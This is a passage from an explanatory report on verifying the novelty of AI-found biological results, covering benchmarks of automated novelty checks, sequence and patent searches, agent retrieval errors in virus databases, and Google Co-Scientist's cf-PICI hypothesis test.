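| Check | How it decides | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Still rejected without the source | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | A model searches for up to ten rounds, then decides | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
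| CoI-Agent | A model looks for a nearly identical paper | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | A model compares the five closest papers one by one | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ARC | Shared keywords, no language model | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ResearchAgent | A model rates originality from 1 to 5 | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | A model scores the idea against eight papers | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | A model reflects on ten papers | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
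| ClaimNov | Compares claims, then a model decides | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every disguised paper, but only because it rejects almost everything. ARC, which counts shared words, caught most of the lightest disguises and none of the others, as expected. ScholarEval's zeros are partly due to the decision rule, which the researchers had to supply because ScholarEval has none. With the best possible cutoff, it caught 359 disguises but rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas. ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did best, and the difference between them on these two sets could be due to chance.

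ClaimNov's 97% catch rate applies to disguised copies of whole papers, with about 20 candidates in each pool. When the researchers enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, it caught 28 of the 40 hardest disguises, down from 35. It did far worse on ideas that overlapped with earlier work but weren't copies. Human annotators judged that earlier papers had already done 26 of 60 generated ideas, and ClaimNov rejected only one of those 26 (for nine of them, the researchers used a version with a fixed search depth). A check that misses most overlaps can more easily achieve a low false-alarm rate.

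The annotations also make the false-alarm figures in the table less reliable. Seventeen of the 26 annotated ideas came from the set that was supposed to be new, and the researchers estimate that only about 60% of that set was new. So some of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections. The 60% estimate is also rough, because each idea had only one annotator.

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, April 2026) tests novelty metrics without using novelty labels. Liu and Zhai score the same paper against different pools of prior work and check whether the score changes as expected. The score should fall when they add a copy of the paper or some of its claims to the pool, rise when they replace the pool with papers from another field, and fall when they shift the pool to a later period. They tested ten systems, eight of them on the full set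 of tests.

The novelty-scoring systems caught copies more reliably than claims scattered across several papers. The strongest system overall measures a paper's distance from its nearest neighbour in an embedding. Its score fell for every exact copy and for 99% of paraphrases. When Liu and Zhai planted a quarter of a paper's claims across several other papers, the score fell in only 66% of cases, and the AI Scientist's judge did no better than chance. No system reliably scored a paper lower against later work than against the newest earlier work, although later work is more likely to contain the paper's ideas.

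RAG-Novelty, a system in which a language model rates a paper using information about similar ones, lowered its score for only 28% of exact copies. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human reviewers' ratings (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation barely changed when the researchers replaced its summary of the related literature with one for another paper chosen at random. The model seems to have been rating how good the title and abstract sounded, so a polished report on an old finding could do well on such a check.

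OpenNovelty, which extracts a paper's contributions and cites evidence against each, did better in a smaller test on 100 papers about AI for drug discovery and code generation. It correctly attributed every exact copy and 76–78% of the scattered claims, and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. This is good evidence for comparing claims individually, but not for ClaimNov's method of doing so.

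Looking at the 20 nearest papers can turn up earlier work that the nearest-neighbour score misses. For their benchmark, Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. The score responded to the earlier paper in only a quarter of them. That paper was typically the eighth closest, and looking at the nearest 20 would have found it in more than half of the cases.

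Both studies used only AI research. Some of the benchmark's papers are about biomedical AI, but none of its results measure how well a check recognises an old biological finding. Old findings may be harder to recognise in biology because genes and proteins have so many names. However, databases give genes and proteins fixed identifiers, which most ideas in AI lack, and these may make the search easier. In the ClaimNov study, even with a small pool of candidates, the paper a reviewer had named was among the ten closest matches for only 67% of disputed results, compared with 87% of disputed research problems. This is discouraging for biology, where most claims are results.

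### A novelty agent for biology

In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe Deep Research, a biology research system built on their BioAgents framework. One agent plans the work, others analyse data and search the literature, and a separate agent checks for novelty. When an analysis produces a finding, the planning agent can propose searching papers, patents and clinical trials to see whether anyone has already reported it.

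The novelty agent breaks a research question into an intervention, a target, a metric and an organism. In the rat example, these would be the loss of blood supply, *Havcr1*, gene activity and the rat. The agent generates synonyms, combines them into many queries and searches the databases it can access. It also runs an embedding search over stored papers to find those that use unusual terminology.

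The agent then sorts the papers by their titles and abstracts. A paper that mentions both the intervention and the target counts as an exact match, and one that mentions only one of them counts as related. If the agent has the full text of one of the best candidates, it looks there for sentences that contain both terms. Finally, it gives the proposed research one of five labels: identical to earlier work, narrower than it, broader than it, a near miss, or novel. These labels are more informative than a yes or no. The agent also returns its queries and evidence so that a person can check them.

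The breakdown doesn't include the direction of a change, so a paper reporting that *Havcr1* rises and one reporting that it falls would both count as exact matches at the sorting stage. A language model may detect the difference later, but the sorting doesn't require it to. The agent also sorts papers by title and abstract before it reads any full text, so it would usually miss a result that appears only in a supplement.

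Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the data-analysis agent, so there is no accuracy figure for the novelty agent. They advise users to treat its labels as probabilistic. They also warn that the system can read only open-access papers, which they put at about 50–55% of biomedical research, and they cite Elicit's 39.5% as confirmation of the problem. Lau and Golder's data suggest that paywalls were not the main cause of Elicit's result. Of the 76 indexed publications that Elicit failed to retrieve, 51 were open access. Paywalls probably do more harm when a checker compares claims than when it searches for papers, because an abstract often leaves out the tissue, the dose or the direction of a secondary result. Someone with library access should read the closest matches in full before labelling a claim.

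### What an empty search shows

Developers of automated checks have to decide what their system does when a search finds no papers. CoI-Agent lets the idea through. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), an empty search can also raise an idea's grade. Its prompt for judging biomedical ideas has a top grade, "revolutionary", for methods that have never appeared in the field. The prompt lists "zero papers found" as a sign of this, but a poor query could also return zero papers and lead to the same grade.

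The earlier formula for a single empty search can be extended to several. It is simpler to write if *p* now stands for the chance, before any search, that the claim is new to the public record, the opposite of its earlier meaning. *r* is still one search's chance of catching an earlier report, and *k* is the number of independent searches. If the claim is new, every search comes back empty. If it is old, all *k* searches miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. Therefore

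P(new | nothing found) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)^*k*).

If a claim has a 30% chance of being new and a search finds earlier reports 60% of the time when they exist, one empty search raises the chance that the claim is new to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 52%. Three independent empty searches raise it to 87%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the chance were 70% at the start, one empty search would raise it to 85%.

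The studies above suggest rough values for *r*. If *r* were 0.395, Elicit's average recall, one empty search would raise the chance that the finding is new from 0.30 to 0.41. If *r* were 0.945, as for the traditional searches, the chance would rise to 0.89. These values are only a guide, because recall is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, and a novelty check needs to find just one. If five papers report a result and a search has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it will find at least one of them 92% of the time. A search is therefore unlikely to miss a result that many papers report. The main risk comes from results that someone reported only once, in an obscure place or under another name.

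*r* also covers reading the retrieved papers, so a search that finds the right paper still fails if the judge does not recognise the claim in it. This kind of failure accounted for 34 of the 125 publications that Elicit left out.

The formula assumes the searches are independent, but searches of the same index are not. Suppose an index contains 80% of earlier reports, and each search finds 75% of the reports in it. One search then has an *r* of 0.6, as before. Three searches will find nearly everything in the index, but none can find the 20% of reports that it lacks. The chance that all three miss an earlier report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 0.21, instead of the 0.064 that the formula gives. The claim's chance of being new therefore rises to 0.67, not 0.87, and more searches of that index cannot raise it above 0.68.

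Rewording a query can find papers that the first wording missed. But once you have searched one index thoroughly, searching a different collection, such as theses, conference abstracts or papers in another language, usually adds more. Using a different person or tool also usually adds more than repeating the search with the same one. Two agents running on the same language model may think of the same synonyms and overlook the same old gene name, even when they search different indexes.

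More literature searches won't find unpublished work, where *r* is zero, and only asking people can help. A literature search is almost as ineffective when the prior work is a DNA sequence that someone deposited without describing. A repeat array could be in a public genome for years without any paper mentioning it, and finding it would require searching the sequence itself.

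## Searching sequence databases, catalogues and patents

Biologists have deposited far more genome data than they have written about. A laboratory that sequences a phage usually deposits the whole genome in a public database such as GenBank, even if its paper discusses only one or two genes, and software labels the rest. A pattern such as ART can therefore be on record without any sentence describing it. An automatic annotation may mark a "repeat region" beside a gene labelled "reverse transcriptase". A supplementary table may have a row for the enzyme and its neighbours, a catalogue of protein families may list the partner protein under a number, and a patent may include the whole stretch of DNA among thousands of other sequences.

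Some of these records count more strongly than others against a claim that a finding is new. A deposited sequence alone doesn't count as a report of the finding, because an agent that mines a public database can only find DNA that someone has already deposited, and nothing it found could then be new. An annotation that marks both the enzyme and the repeats comes closer to being a report, although possibly no person ever read it. A table row that lists the enzyme, the partner gene and the array as one system is a full match.

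### Finding relatives of a protein

The usual first step is BLAST, a program that looks for stretches of a query sequence that line up with stretches of the sequences in a database. For each match it reports the identity (the share of aligned letters that are the same), the coverage (the share of the query that the alignment includes) and an E-value, which is the number of equally good matches to expect by chance. For a query of *m* letters, a database of *n* letters and a match with a score of *S* bits,

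*E* = *mn* / 2^*S*.

Suppose a protein 400 amino acids long has a 50-bit match. In a curated collection of 100 million amino acids, *E* is about 0.00004, and the match is almost certainly a real relative. The database that Claude's agents searched had 1.9 billion clusters. If each is represented by a protein of about 260 amino acids, *E* for the same match is about 0.18, which is too high to rely on. A distant relative can therefore miss the cutoff just because the database is large.

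BLAST also searches only the collection the user selects. The standard DNA collection at NCBI, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, leaves out patent sequences and most draft genomes, including many that researchers have assembled from soil, seawater and gut samples. Many phages are known only from such samples, so a searcher has to select the draft-genome collections separately.

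A profile search can detect more distant relatives. Software aligns the known members of a protein family and calculates how often each amino acid occurs at each position. The resulting profile hidden Markov model also allows for insertions and deletions. Reverse transcriptases, for example, nearly always have two aspartates side by side in the active site. If 95% of a family has aspartate at some position, and aspartate makes up 5% of amino acids in proteins generally, a match there adds log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, to the score. A match at a position that varies freely adds almost nothing. The search can therefore find a relative that shares few amino acids with any known member, as long as it shares the conserved ones.

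A profile search misses families that have no profile, and a match to a broad profile isn't very informative. For example, *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* reports at least one probable reverse transcriptase in 8,244 of 20,036 complete bacterial genomes. Its software, myRT, assigns each enzyme to a class, which is more useful for a novelty check than a broad match.

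Structure comparison can find even more distant relatives, because proteins often keep their shape after their sequences have diverged. According to MIT's account, Feng Zhang's team used it to find TIGR, the RNA-guided system mentioned earlier. They started with the part of the CRISPR protein Cas9 that binds its guide RNA and searched hundreds of millions of proteins with known or predicted structures. That led them to the protein IS110, whose RNA-binding features they used for another search. The hits were too diverse for standard family-tree methods, so the team grouped them with a language model trained on proteins. One group stood out because its genes had regularly spaced repeats beside them.

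This method depends on accurate predicted structures, and it is less useful for distinguishing proteins that share the same basic shape, as reverse transcriptases do. It may be more useful for ART's partner protein, whose function is unknown. Standard tools can't assign a function to about half of the genes in a typical phage genome, but many of those genes may belong to known families. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a search for phage proteins that were new to science. Traditional annotation had simply missed most of the candidates.

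### How similar is "the same"?

A low E-value is evidence that two proteins share an ancestor, but it doesn't show that they belong to the same family in any useful sense, since all reverse transcriptases are related. Databases often use fixed cutoffs instead. UniRef50, for example, groups proteins that match a representative sequence at 50% or more of the aligned positions, over at least 80% of its length. The length requirement excludes proteins that share a short, nearly identical section but are otherwise unrelated.

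No single similarity cutoff reproduces the groups that biologists use. Retrons are bacterial systems in which a reverse transcriptase copies part of a dedicated RNA into DNA. According to *Retrons and their applications in genome engineering*, the reverse transcriptases of experimentally validated retrons share about 25% similarity with one another on average, and about 12–14% with enzymes from two other classes. A 50% cutoff would split most retrons into separate families, while a 20% cutoff would keep the average pair together.

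But a 20% cutoff would also merge DRT2 and DRT9, two bacterial defence systems. *Non-coding RNA mediates the defense-associated reverse transcriptase (DRT) anti-phage oligomerization transition* reports that their reverse transcriptases are about 30% similar. Biologists count the two systems as separate even though they share an ancestor and a layout. DRT2 makes DNA that becomes a gene for a toxic protein, while DRT9 makes long strings of a single DNA letter. The two papers may not have measured similarity in exactly the same way, but the problem would remain even if they had.

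Whether two families count as "the same" is a judgement that depends on the claim. If an agent reports a new family of enzymes, a checker should build a family tree that includes the known families and see whether the new enzymes branch off outside all of them. If it reports a new combination of parts, as Anthropic did with ART, similarity between the enzymes doesn't show whether the combination is already known. An enzyme 95% identical to a catalogued one can still be part of a new system if nobody had recorded the array and the partner gene. It is best to choose the criterion before running the search, because a cutoff chosen afterwards can make almost any result look new or old.

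### Looking at the surrounding DNA

To find the other parts of a system, a searcher collects the genes for close relatives of the enzyme, takes the DNA on either side of each gene, sorts the neighbouring genes into families and counts how often each family appears. The method works well for bacterial defence systems because their genes tend to cluster together. In *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, Tang, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) chose to study an enzyme partly because it was so often found in these clusters.

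The count has to allow for duplicates. If 40 phages have the same pair of genes but 36 of them are nearly identical, there are about five independent cases. A neighbourhood search misses partners encoded elsewhere in the genome, very short genes that software doesn't recognise, and anything beyond the end of an incomplete sequence.

Repeats need their own search, and common tools could miss ART's. Programs for finding CRISPR arrays typically look for repeats of roughly 20 to 50 letters, separated by spacers of similar length. Yoon and colleagues describe an array with units of about 200 letters. If each unit contains a 30-letter repeat, the spacers are about 170 letters long, and a CRISPR finder on its usual settings would probably report nothing. ART's absence from a CRISPR catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody had recorded the array. A general repeat finder could also miss the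 array, because it looks for neighbouring units that resemble each other along their whole length, and these might match over only 30 letters in 200. Aligning the DNA with itself is slower, but it can reveal short repeats at any spacing.

Searching for the layout, an array of evenly spaced repeats close to a reverse transcriptase gene, makes more sense than searching for the repeat's exact sequence. An exact search can miss related phages, which may have different repeats, and it can return matches that occur by chance. In random DNA, a given 20-letter sequence turns up about once in every 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) letters, and GenBank contains tens of trillions.

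### Searching patents

Patent applicants who disclose DNA or protein sequences generally have to submit them in a machine-readable list. Sequence databases import many of these lists, and NCBI's BLAST has separate patent collections for DNA and proteins. A match identifies the patent and the sequence's number in its list, but the searcher has to read the patent to find out what the applicant said about that sequence. A patent on gene-editing enzymes may list thousands of sequences and discuss only a few, so a keyword search can easily miss the relevant sequence.

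A sequence search can also miss patents if it accepts only exact matches. Applicants often claim every protein that is, say, at least 90% identical to a listed one, so a patent may cover a protein it doesn't list.

Patent offices normally keep applications secret until 18 months after the first filing. When Anthropic announced ART on 23 September 2026, an application first filed after about 23 March 2025 would usually still have been secret. An empty search result is therefore not evidence that nobody filed in the previous 18 months, and a checker should repeat the search later.

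### A worked check: an enzyme beside an array

Suppose ART were still unknown, and an agent reported it as a reverse transcriptase beside a repeat array in a phage. That description is too broad to show that the finding is new. *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* notes that some CRISPR systems also have a reverse transcriptase, which helps them store pieces of RNA in their arrays. The checker should therefore first look for *cas* genes nearby. ART has none, so it is not an ordinary CRISPR system.

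The next step is to classify the enzyme. Mestre, who disputes Anthropic's priority, is the first author of two of the main classifications to consult. In *Systematic prediction of genes functionally associated with bacterial retrons*, Mestre, González-Delgado and colleagues (2020) sorted retrons into 13 types and found that a retron generally has three components: the reverse transcriptase, a non-coding RNA, and an additional protein or an extra section of the enzyme. A system with an enzyme, a partner gene and RNA from an array has a broadly similar structure, so a checker needs to compare it with all 13 types. The 2020 reference set has 1,928 sequences, according to *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource*. That survey labels some of its own candidates "type XI-like", which leaves open how different a lineage must be to count as a new type.

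The second classification covers enzymes outside the better-known classes. *UG/Abi* (Mestre, Gao and colleagues, 2022) catalogued a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases linked to defence. Many have names beginning with UG, for "unknown group", and there are at least 42 UG families. The paper also reports one of these systems in human gut viruses that infect two large groups of bacteria, the Bacteroidetes and the Firmicutes. The data on ART's RNA came from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, which belongs to the Firmicutes. This is a good reason to compare ART's enzyme with the ones in the paper, though it isn't a match. Anthropic accepts that the enzyme itself was known, so the checker should search the text and supplementary tables for any mention of the array or the partner gene.

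The catalogue has also changed since 2022. Tang and colleagues showed that UG17 protects bacteria from phages and renamed it DRT10. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, Sánchez-Nieto, Martínez-Abarca and colleagues showed the same for a system in the UG5 family, now called DRT11, in *A UG5 reverse transcriptase-nitrilase antiviral module confers phage immunity* (2026). A search that uses only the 2022 names or only the newer ones could miss relevant records.

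Two known systems are particularly easy to confuse with ART. The first, TIGR-Tas, consists of TIGR arrays and the Tas proteins encoded beside them. Like ART, it has repeat arrays and occurs mostly in phages. Zhang's team found more than 20,000 Tas proteins. All of them have a part that binds RNA from the array, and some also have a part that cuts DNA. Others appear to bind other proteins and may guide them to DNA targets. The obvious difference is the reverse transcriptase next to ART's array, but that may not be enough to separate the two systems. If ART's partner protein had the RNA-binding structure typical of Tas, ART might be a TIGR system that works with a reverse transcriptase. A checker should therefore compare the partner protein with Tas by both sequence profile and structure.

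The second is DRT10, which a text search for "reverse transcriptase" and "tandem repeat" would find straight away. In DRT10, though, the repeats are in the DNA that the enzyme makes. The enzyme copies a nine-letter template within a 137-letter RNA, and the template's first four letters occur again immediately after its last. When the enzyme finishes copying the template, the new DNA comes loose and pairs with that second set of four letters, and the enzyme copies the template again. It can do this many times, although the genome contains only one full copy of the template.

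Tang and colleagues found the repeats by sequencing DNA from bacteria and looking at the fragments that did not match the genome. The nine-letter sequence appeared in 5.9% of those fragments when the enzyme worked and in 0.13% when the researchers disabled it. A repeat finder run on the bacterial genome would not have found these repeats. Mestre co-wrote the paper, but DRT10 is a different system from ART, so it doesn't support his claim to have found ART first.

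| System | Main protein | Partner | Where the repeats are | Found mostly in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Reverse transcriptase | Protein of unknown function | In the genome, in units of about 200 letters | Jumbo phages |
| TIGR-Tas | Tas protein, which binds RNA | Sometimes another protein | In the genome, beside the Tas gene | Phages |
| DRT10 | Reverse transcriptase | A protein with a SLATT domain | In the DNA that the enzyme makes | Bacteria |
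| CRISPR with a reverse transcriptase | Cas proteins | Reverse transcriptase | In the genome, between stored pieces of DNA | Bacteria |

Based on these descriptions, ART's enzyme is known, but the system's combination of parts differs from those of the three other systems in the table. The right label for the combination is "not found", with a list of the databases and tables the checker searched.

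### When an agent runs the search

An agent can do most of this work, but it may fail to retrieve records that are in the database. The NCBI Virus study mentioned earlier, *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026), measured how often this happens. NCBI Virus is a website that brings together virus sequences from several public databases. The team wrote 120 queries about 40 disease-causing viruses or groups of viruses. A typical query asked for the number of Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Each query had one to nine filters, such as host, place, date and sequence length. The researchers ran the queries by hand on the website to get the correct counts, which ranged from 0 to 3,226.

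Six agents answered every query three times. The researchers then repeated the test after telling the agents to use gget virus, a program the team had written to apply the website's filters in a fixed way. An answer counted as correct only if the number was exactly right.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (running on Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
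| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Luebbert, one of the researchers, gives an example of how much the answers could vary. A query for Ebola virus samples from the start of the 2014 epidemic should have returned 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts. The team used each set to estimate when the outbreak's viruses last shared an ancestor. The complete set gave January 2014. The set of 106 looked plausible but had no sequences from Guinea, and it gave April 2014. One of the smaller sets gave 1922.

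Agents often got too few records because the database returns large results in batches of up to 1,000, and they stopped before the last batch. They got too many when they applied a filter wrongly. Accuracy fell sharply once a query had more than three or four filters. Some records were hard to find because the information was in an unexpected place. One query was for influenza sequences from Korea. Three records matched, but their location fields were empty and "Korea" appeared only in the virus names. An agent that filtered by the location field would have missed all three and could have reported that no such sequences existed.

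The fixed tool didn't prevent every error. Some agents filtered its correct output again and removed valid records, and GPT-5.2-pro didn't use the tool in 25 runs despite being instructed to. The models are also no longer the newest, and Luebbert expects that agents may soon manage without such tools. The accuracy figures also don't show how often an agent would miss prior work. An agent that retrieves 265 of 266 records fails the benchmark, but it would probably still find the one record that matters to a novelty check. A correct count also doesn't guarantee that the agent retrieved the right records.

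"No match found" may be a retrieval error, and running the agent again may not expose it. GPT-5.5 was wrong on nearly 9% of runs, but its answers were almost perfectly consistent, so it usually repeated the same mistake. A better test is to search for something known to be in the database. This is easy when an agent found the pattern by mining a public database, because the genome containing the pattern is already there. If a search for the pattern doesn't return at least that genome, the search has failed, and its empty result is no evidence that the finding is new.

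## Asking about unpublished work

Even a search that passes this control covers only what people have made public, and in an active field much recent work isn't public yet. Universities often let doctoral students embargo a thesis for a year or more so that they can publish papers from it first. A conference may print a short abstract of a talk but keep no copy of the slide that showed the result. Only an editor and a few referees have seen a manuscript in review, and they have agreed not to discuss it. Laboratory notes may never be made public.

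Some groups also withhold results on purpose. In Europe and many other places, inventors who describe an invention in public before filing a patent application can lose the right to a patent. A laboratory that sees commercial value in a result therefore has good reason to keep it secret, so results with obvious uses may be among the hardest to find.

The search has zero chance of catching an earlier record of any of this work (*r* = 0 in the earlier formulas). Asking people is the only way to raise that chance.

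### Asking specialists before an announcement

The literature and database searches usually produce a list of people to ask, because researchers whose work matches the finding most closely are the most likely to have unpublished results that go further. In ART's case, the list would have included Mestre. Each specialist can suggest others.

It helps to begin with an open question, such as whether the specialist has noticed anything unusual beside a certain group of enzymes. A specialist who describes a repeat array before being told about it gives much better evidence of having already found it than one who recognises it after reading the agent's report. The checker can then send the exact claim, split into its parts, and ask which parts the specialist had already found and what dated records exist.

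A competitor who learns of the finding from the checker's question could rush out a paper. The checker can reduce this risk by first depositing a dated copy of the claim outside the laboratory. A scientist with a patent pending may reply, "I can't discuss that," which doesn't rule out that they have already made the same finding.

Suppose ten laboratories study an enzyme family, and there is a 40% chance that one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, has the finding in its unpublished notes. The checker writes to six of them, and a laboratory that had the finding would say so two times out of three. If the earlier work exists, the checker has a 40% chance of learning about it. If no laboratory reports it, the probability that it exists falls from 40% to 29%. If the checker wrote to all ten and none reported it, the probability would fall to 18%. Another literature search would leave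 it at 40% because the work is unpublished.

A preprint can reach people the checker didn't think to ask. In it, the authors should state each part of the claim, list the databases they searched and when, and ask readers to send any earlier record of the finding. The preprint's date protects the authors' priority, so they lose little by waiting a few weeks before issuing a press release. If someone sends an earlier record that holds up, the authors can post a new version that credits it, which is much easier than correcting news stories.

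### Records that establish an earlier date

A scientist who replies "we already had this" needs a record that contained the claim on a certain date. The date is more convincing if someone with no stake in the matter assigned it.

| Record | Who assigns the date | Strength of the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or preprint | Journal or server | Very strong | It may only imply the claim |
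| Patent application | Patent office | Very strong | It usually stays secret for 18 months, and may list a sequence without describing it |
| Thesis under embargo | University | Strong | Outsiders can't read it without permission |
| Manuscript in review | Journal | Strong | Outsiders can't read it unless the authors release it |
| Sequence deposited for later release | Database | Strong | It shows that the team had the DNA, not that anyone noticed the pattern |
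| Digital fingerprint of a file | Outside timestamping service | Strong | The owner could lodge many guesses and reveal only the right one |
| Email to another institution, or a draft in cloud storage | Email or cloud company | Fairly strong | It often describes only part of the finding |
| Signed and witnessed notebook page | A colleague | Moderate | The witness usually works in the same laboratory |
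| File date on the scientist's own computer | The owner's computer | Weak | The owner can change it |
| Memory | Nobody | Very weak | People mix up what they knew then with what they learned later |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the string, so a scientist can publish the string, keep the file secret, and later prove that the file existed at the time.

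There may be fairly strong evidence for when Mestre wrote his drafts. He kept some of them on a Claude account, so Anthropic, the company he is in dispute with, may have dated copies on its servers. Those copies could be some of the best evidence for his claim.

### How often people find the same thing

Two groups can reach the same result without either copying the other. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases in detail. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and between four and nine in the remaining 34. The discoveries fell within a single year in only about a fifth of the cases and were at least ten years apart in about a third, so a race between rivals can't explain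 them all.

Merton also thought that many discoveries made by one scientist would have been made by others too if publication had not cut their work short. A scientist who sees the result in print often drops the project, and nobody hears of it. Merton cited scientists' old habit of leaving sealed, dated manuscripts with academies as evidence that they expect rivals to reach the same result.

His count doesn't show how likely any given discovery is to be made independently by someone else, because he started from known cases of multiple discovery. The argument about abandoned projects is also hard to test, since they leave little trace. Warren Hagstrom's survey of about 1,700 academic scientists, published in 1974, gives a better idea of the rate. More than 60% said that someone else had published their result before them at least once.

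AI agents will probably make such coincidences more common, because agents that run on the same few models and read the same public genomes will tend to notice the same oddities. Some of their findings will match unpublished drafts even if nothing has leaked.

### Google's Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

An unpublished result can also serve as a blind test, in which the person asking knows the answer and the AI system should not. In 2024, Penadés and Costa's teams at Imperial College London ran such a test on Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament.

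A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of DNA in bacterial genomes that spread by hijacking phages. Most take nearly all their parts from the phage, but the capsid-forming kind (cf-PICIs) make their own small capsids and pack their DNA into them, though they have no tails of their own. Researchers didn't know how cf-PICIs had spread to so many species when most phages can infect only a few.

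The Imperial scientists found that bacteria burst and release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, the capsids attach to loose tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species they can enter. Penadés told The Cognitive Revolution that the finding came from an experiment in which a student deleted the dormant phages in an *E. coli* genome one at a time. Deleting one of them stopped the cf-PICI from spreading but not from copying itself, which suggested that one phage activated it and another supplied the tails. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) later reported the experiments.

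Costa's laboratory had first asked Co-Scientist about conjugation, a different way for bacteria to exchange DNA. Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses that would have taken months to test. Penadés suggested asking a question to which they already had the answer, so that they could check the response immediately. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the question was how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. The short prompt included some background but none of the unpublished data.

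Co-Scientist took two days and again returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with tails from diverse phages and so reach more hosts. It also suggested studying the adapter and connector, two proteins the team already knew determine which tails fit a capsid. Its suggestion that the islands might spread by conjugation was new to the team, which has begun to test it.

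Much of the top answer was already in print. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), from Penadés's own group, had reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails from phages. *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, described the islands as stealing the tails of "helper" phages, the ones that activate them. The step not yet in print was that the islands could also take tails from other phages.

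*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article that Kowatek reposted, reports that Co-Scientist also had access to the 2023 paper. The article suggests that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked an apparent limit that had stopped the humans. Penadés similarly said that his team had always assumed that only complete particles, with their tails attached, leave an infected cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and the system put the pieces together.

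| Part of the explanation | In print before the test? | In Co-Scientist's answer? | In the team's unpublished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make capsids but need phage tails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Yes, for decades | Yes | Yes |
| Tails from different phages carry cf-PICIs into new species | Only in separate pieces | Yes, ranked first | Yes |
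| Capsids leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | Only as test-tube mixtures of mutant phages | No | Yes |

Penadés said that when the scientists asked Co-Scientist in a second round how these particles would form, "the reply was crap". He also said Co-Scientist's output lacked many of the new concepts in his team's paper.

The evidence that Co-Scientist had not seen the team's results is fairly good. Costa said that the team had kept them secret until it could file for a patent. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company said it didn't, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) concludes from the secrecy that Co-Scientist "could have known nothing" of the study. That is probably true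 of the experiments, but the system did have strong hints, because a preprint of the 2023 paper had been public since 8 September 2022.

The team also gave the same input to other AI systems, and none found the answer. This is some evidence that the prompt didn't give the answer away. But New Scientist reported that some of those systems failed even when they had the paper describing the answer, so their failures are a poor measure of how hard the question was.

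Google makes a stronger claim for the result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts Co-Scientist's two days with the "most of a decade" that Penadés's team needed, and argues that the insight would have saved the team years. The Nature version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), reports that with "only minimal background information" the system proposed a hypothesis that "precisely matched" the team's main discovery. Its paragraph on the test doesn't mention the 2023 paper. Penadés and Costa are among the Nature paper's authors, although Penadés said he had received no funding from Google.

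"Precisely matched" is accurate about the use of different tails, but not about how the particles form. The time comparison is also uneven, because the team's years included discovering the cf-PICIs and doing experiments, and Co-Scientist did neither. Still, the idea might well have saved time. The specialists had the same facts for years without connecting them, and a hypothesis at the top of a list of five would have been an obvious one to test.

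One success is weak evidence of how often Co-Scientist is right. Penadés called the question "the perfect system to test", because all the pieces were available. Testing a system on a set of questions chosen in advance gives a success rate. In February 2026, for example, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six.

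### Three human results that Kosmos reproduced

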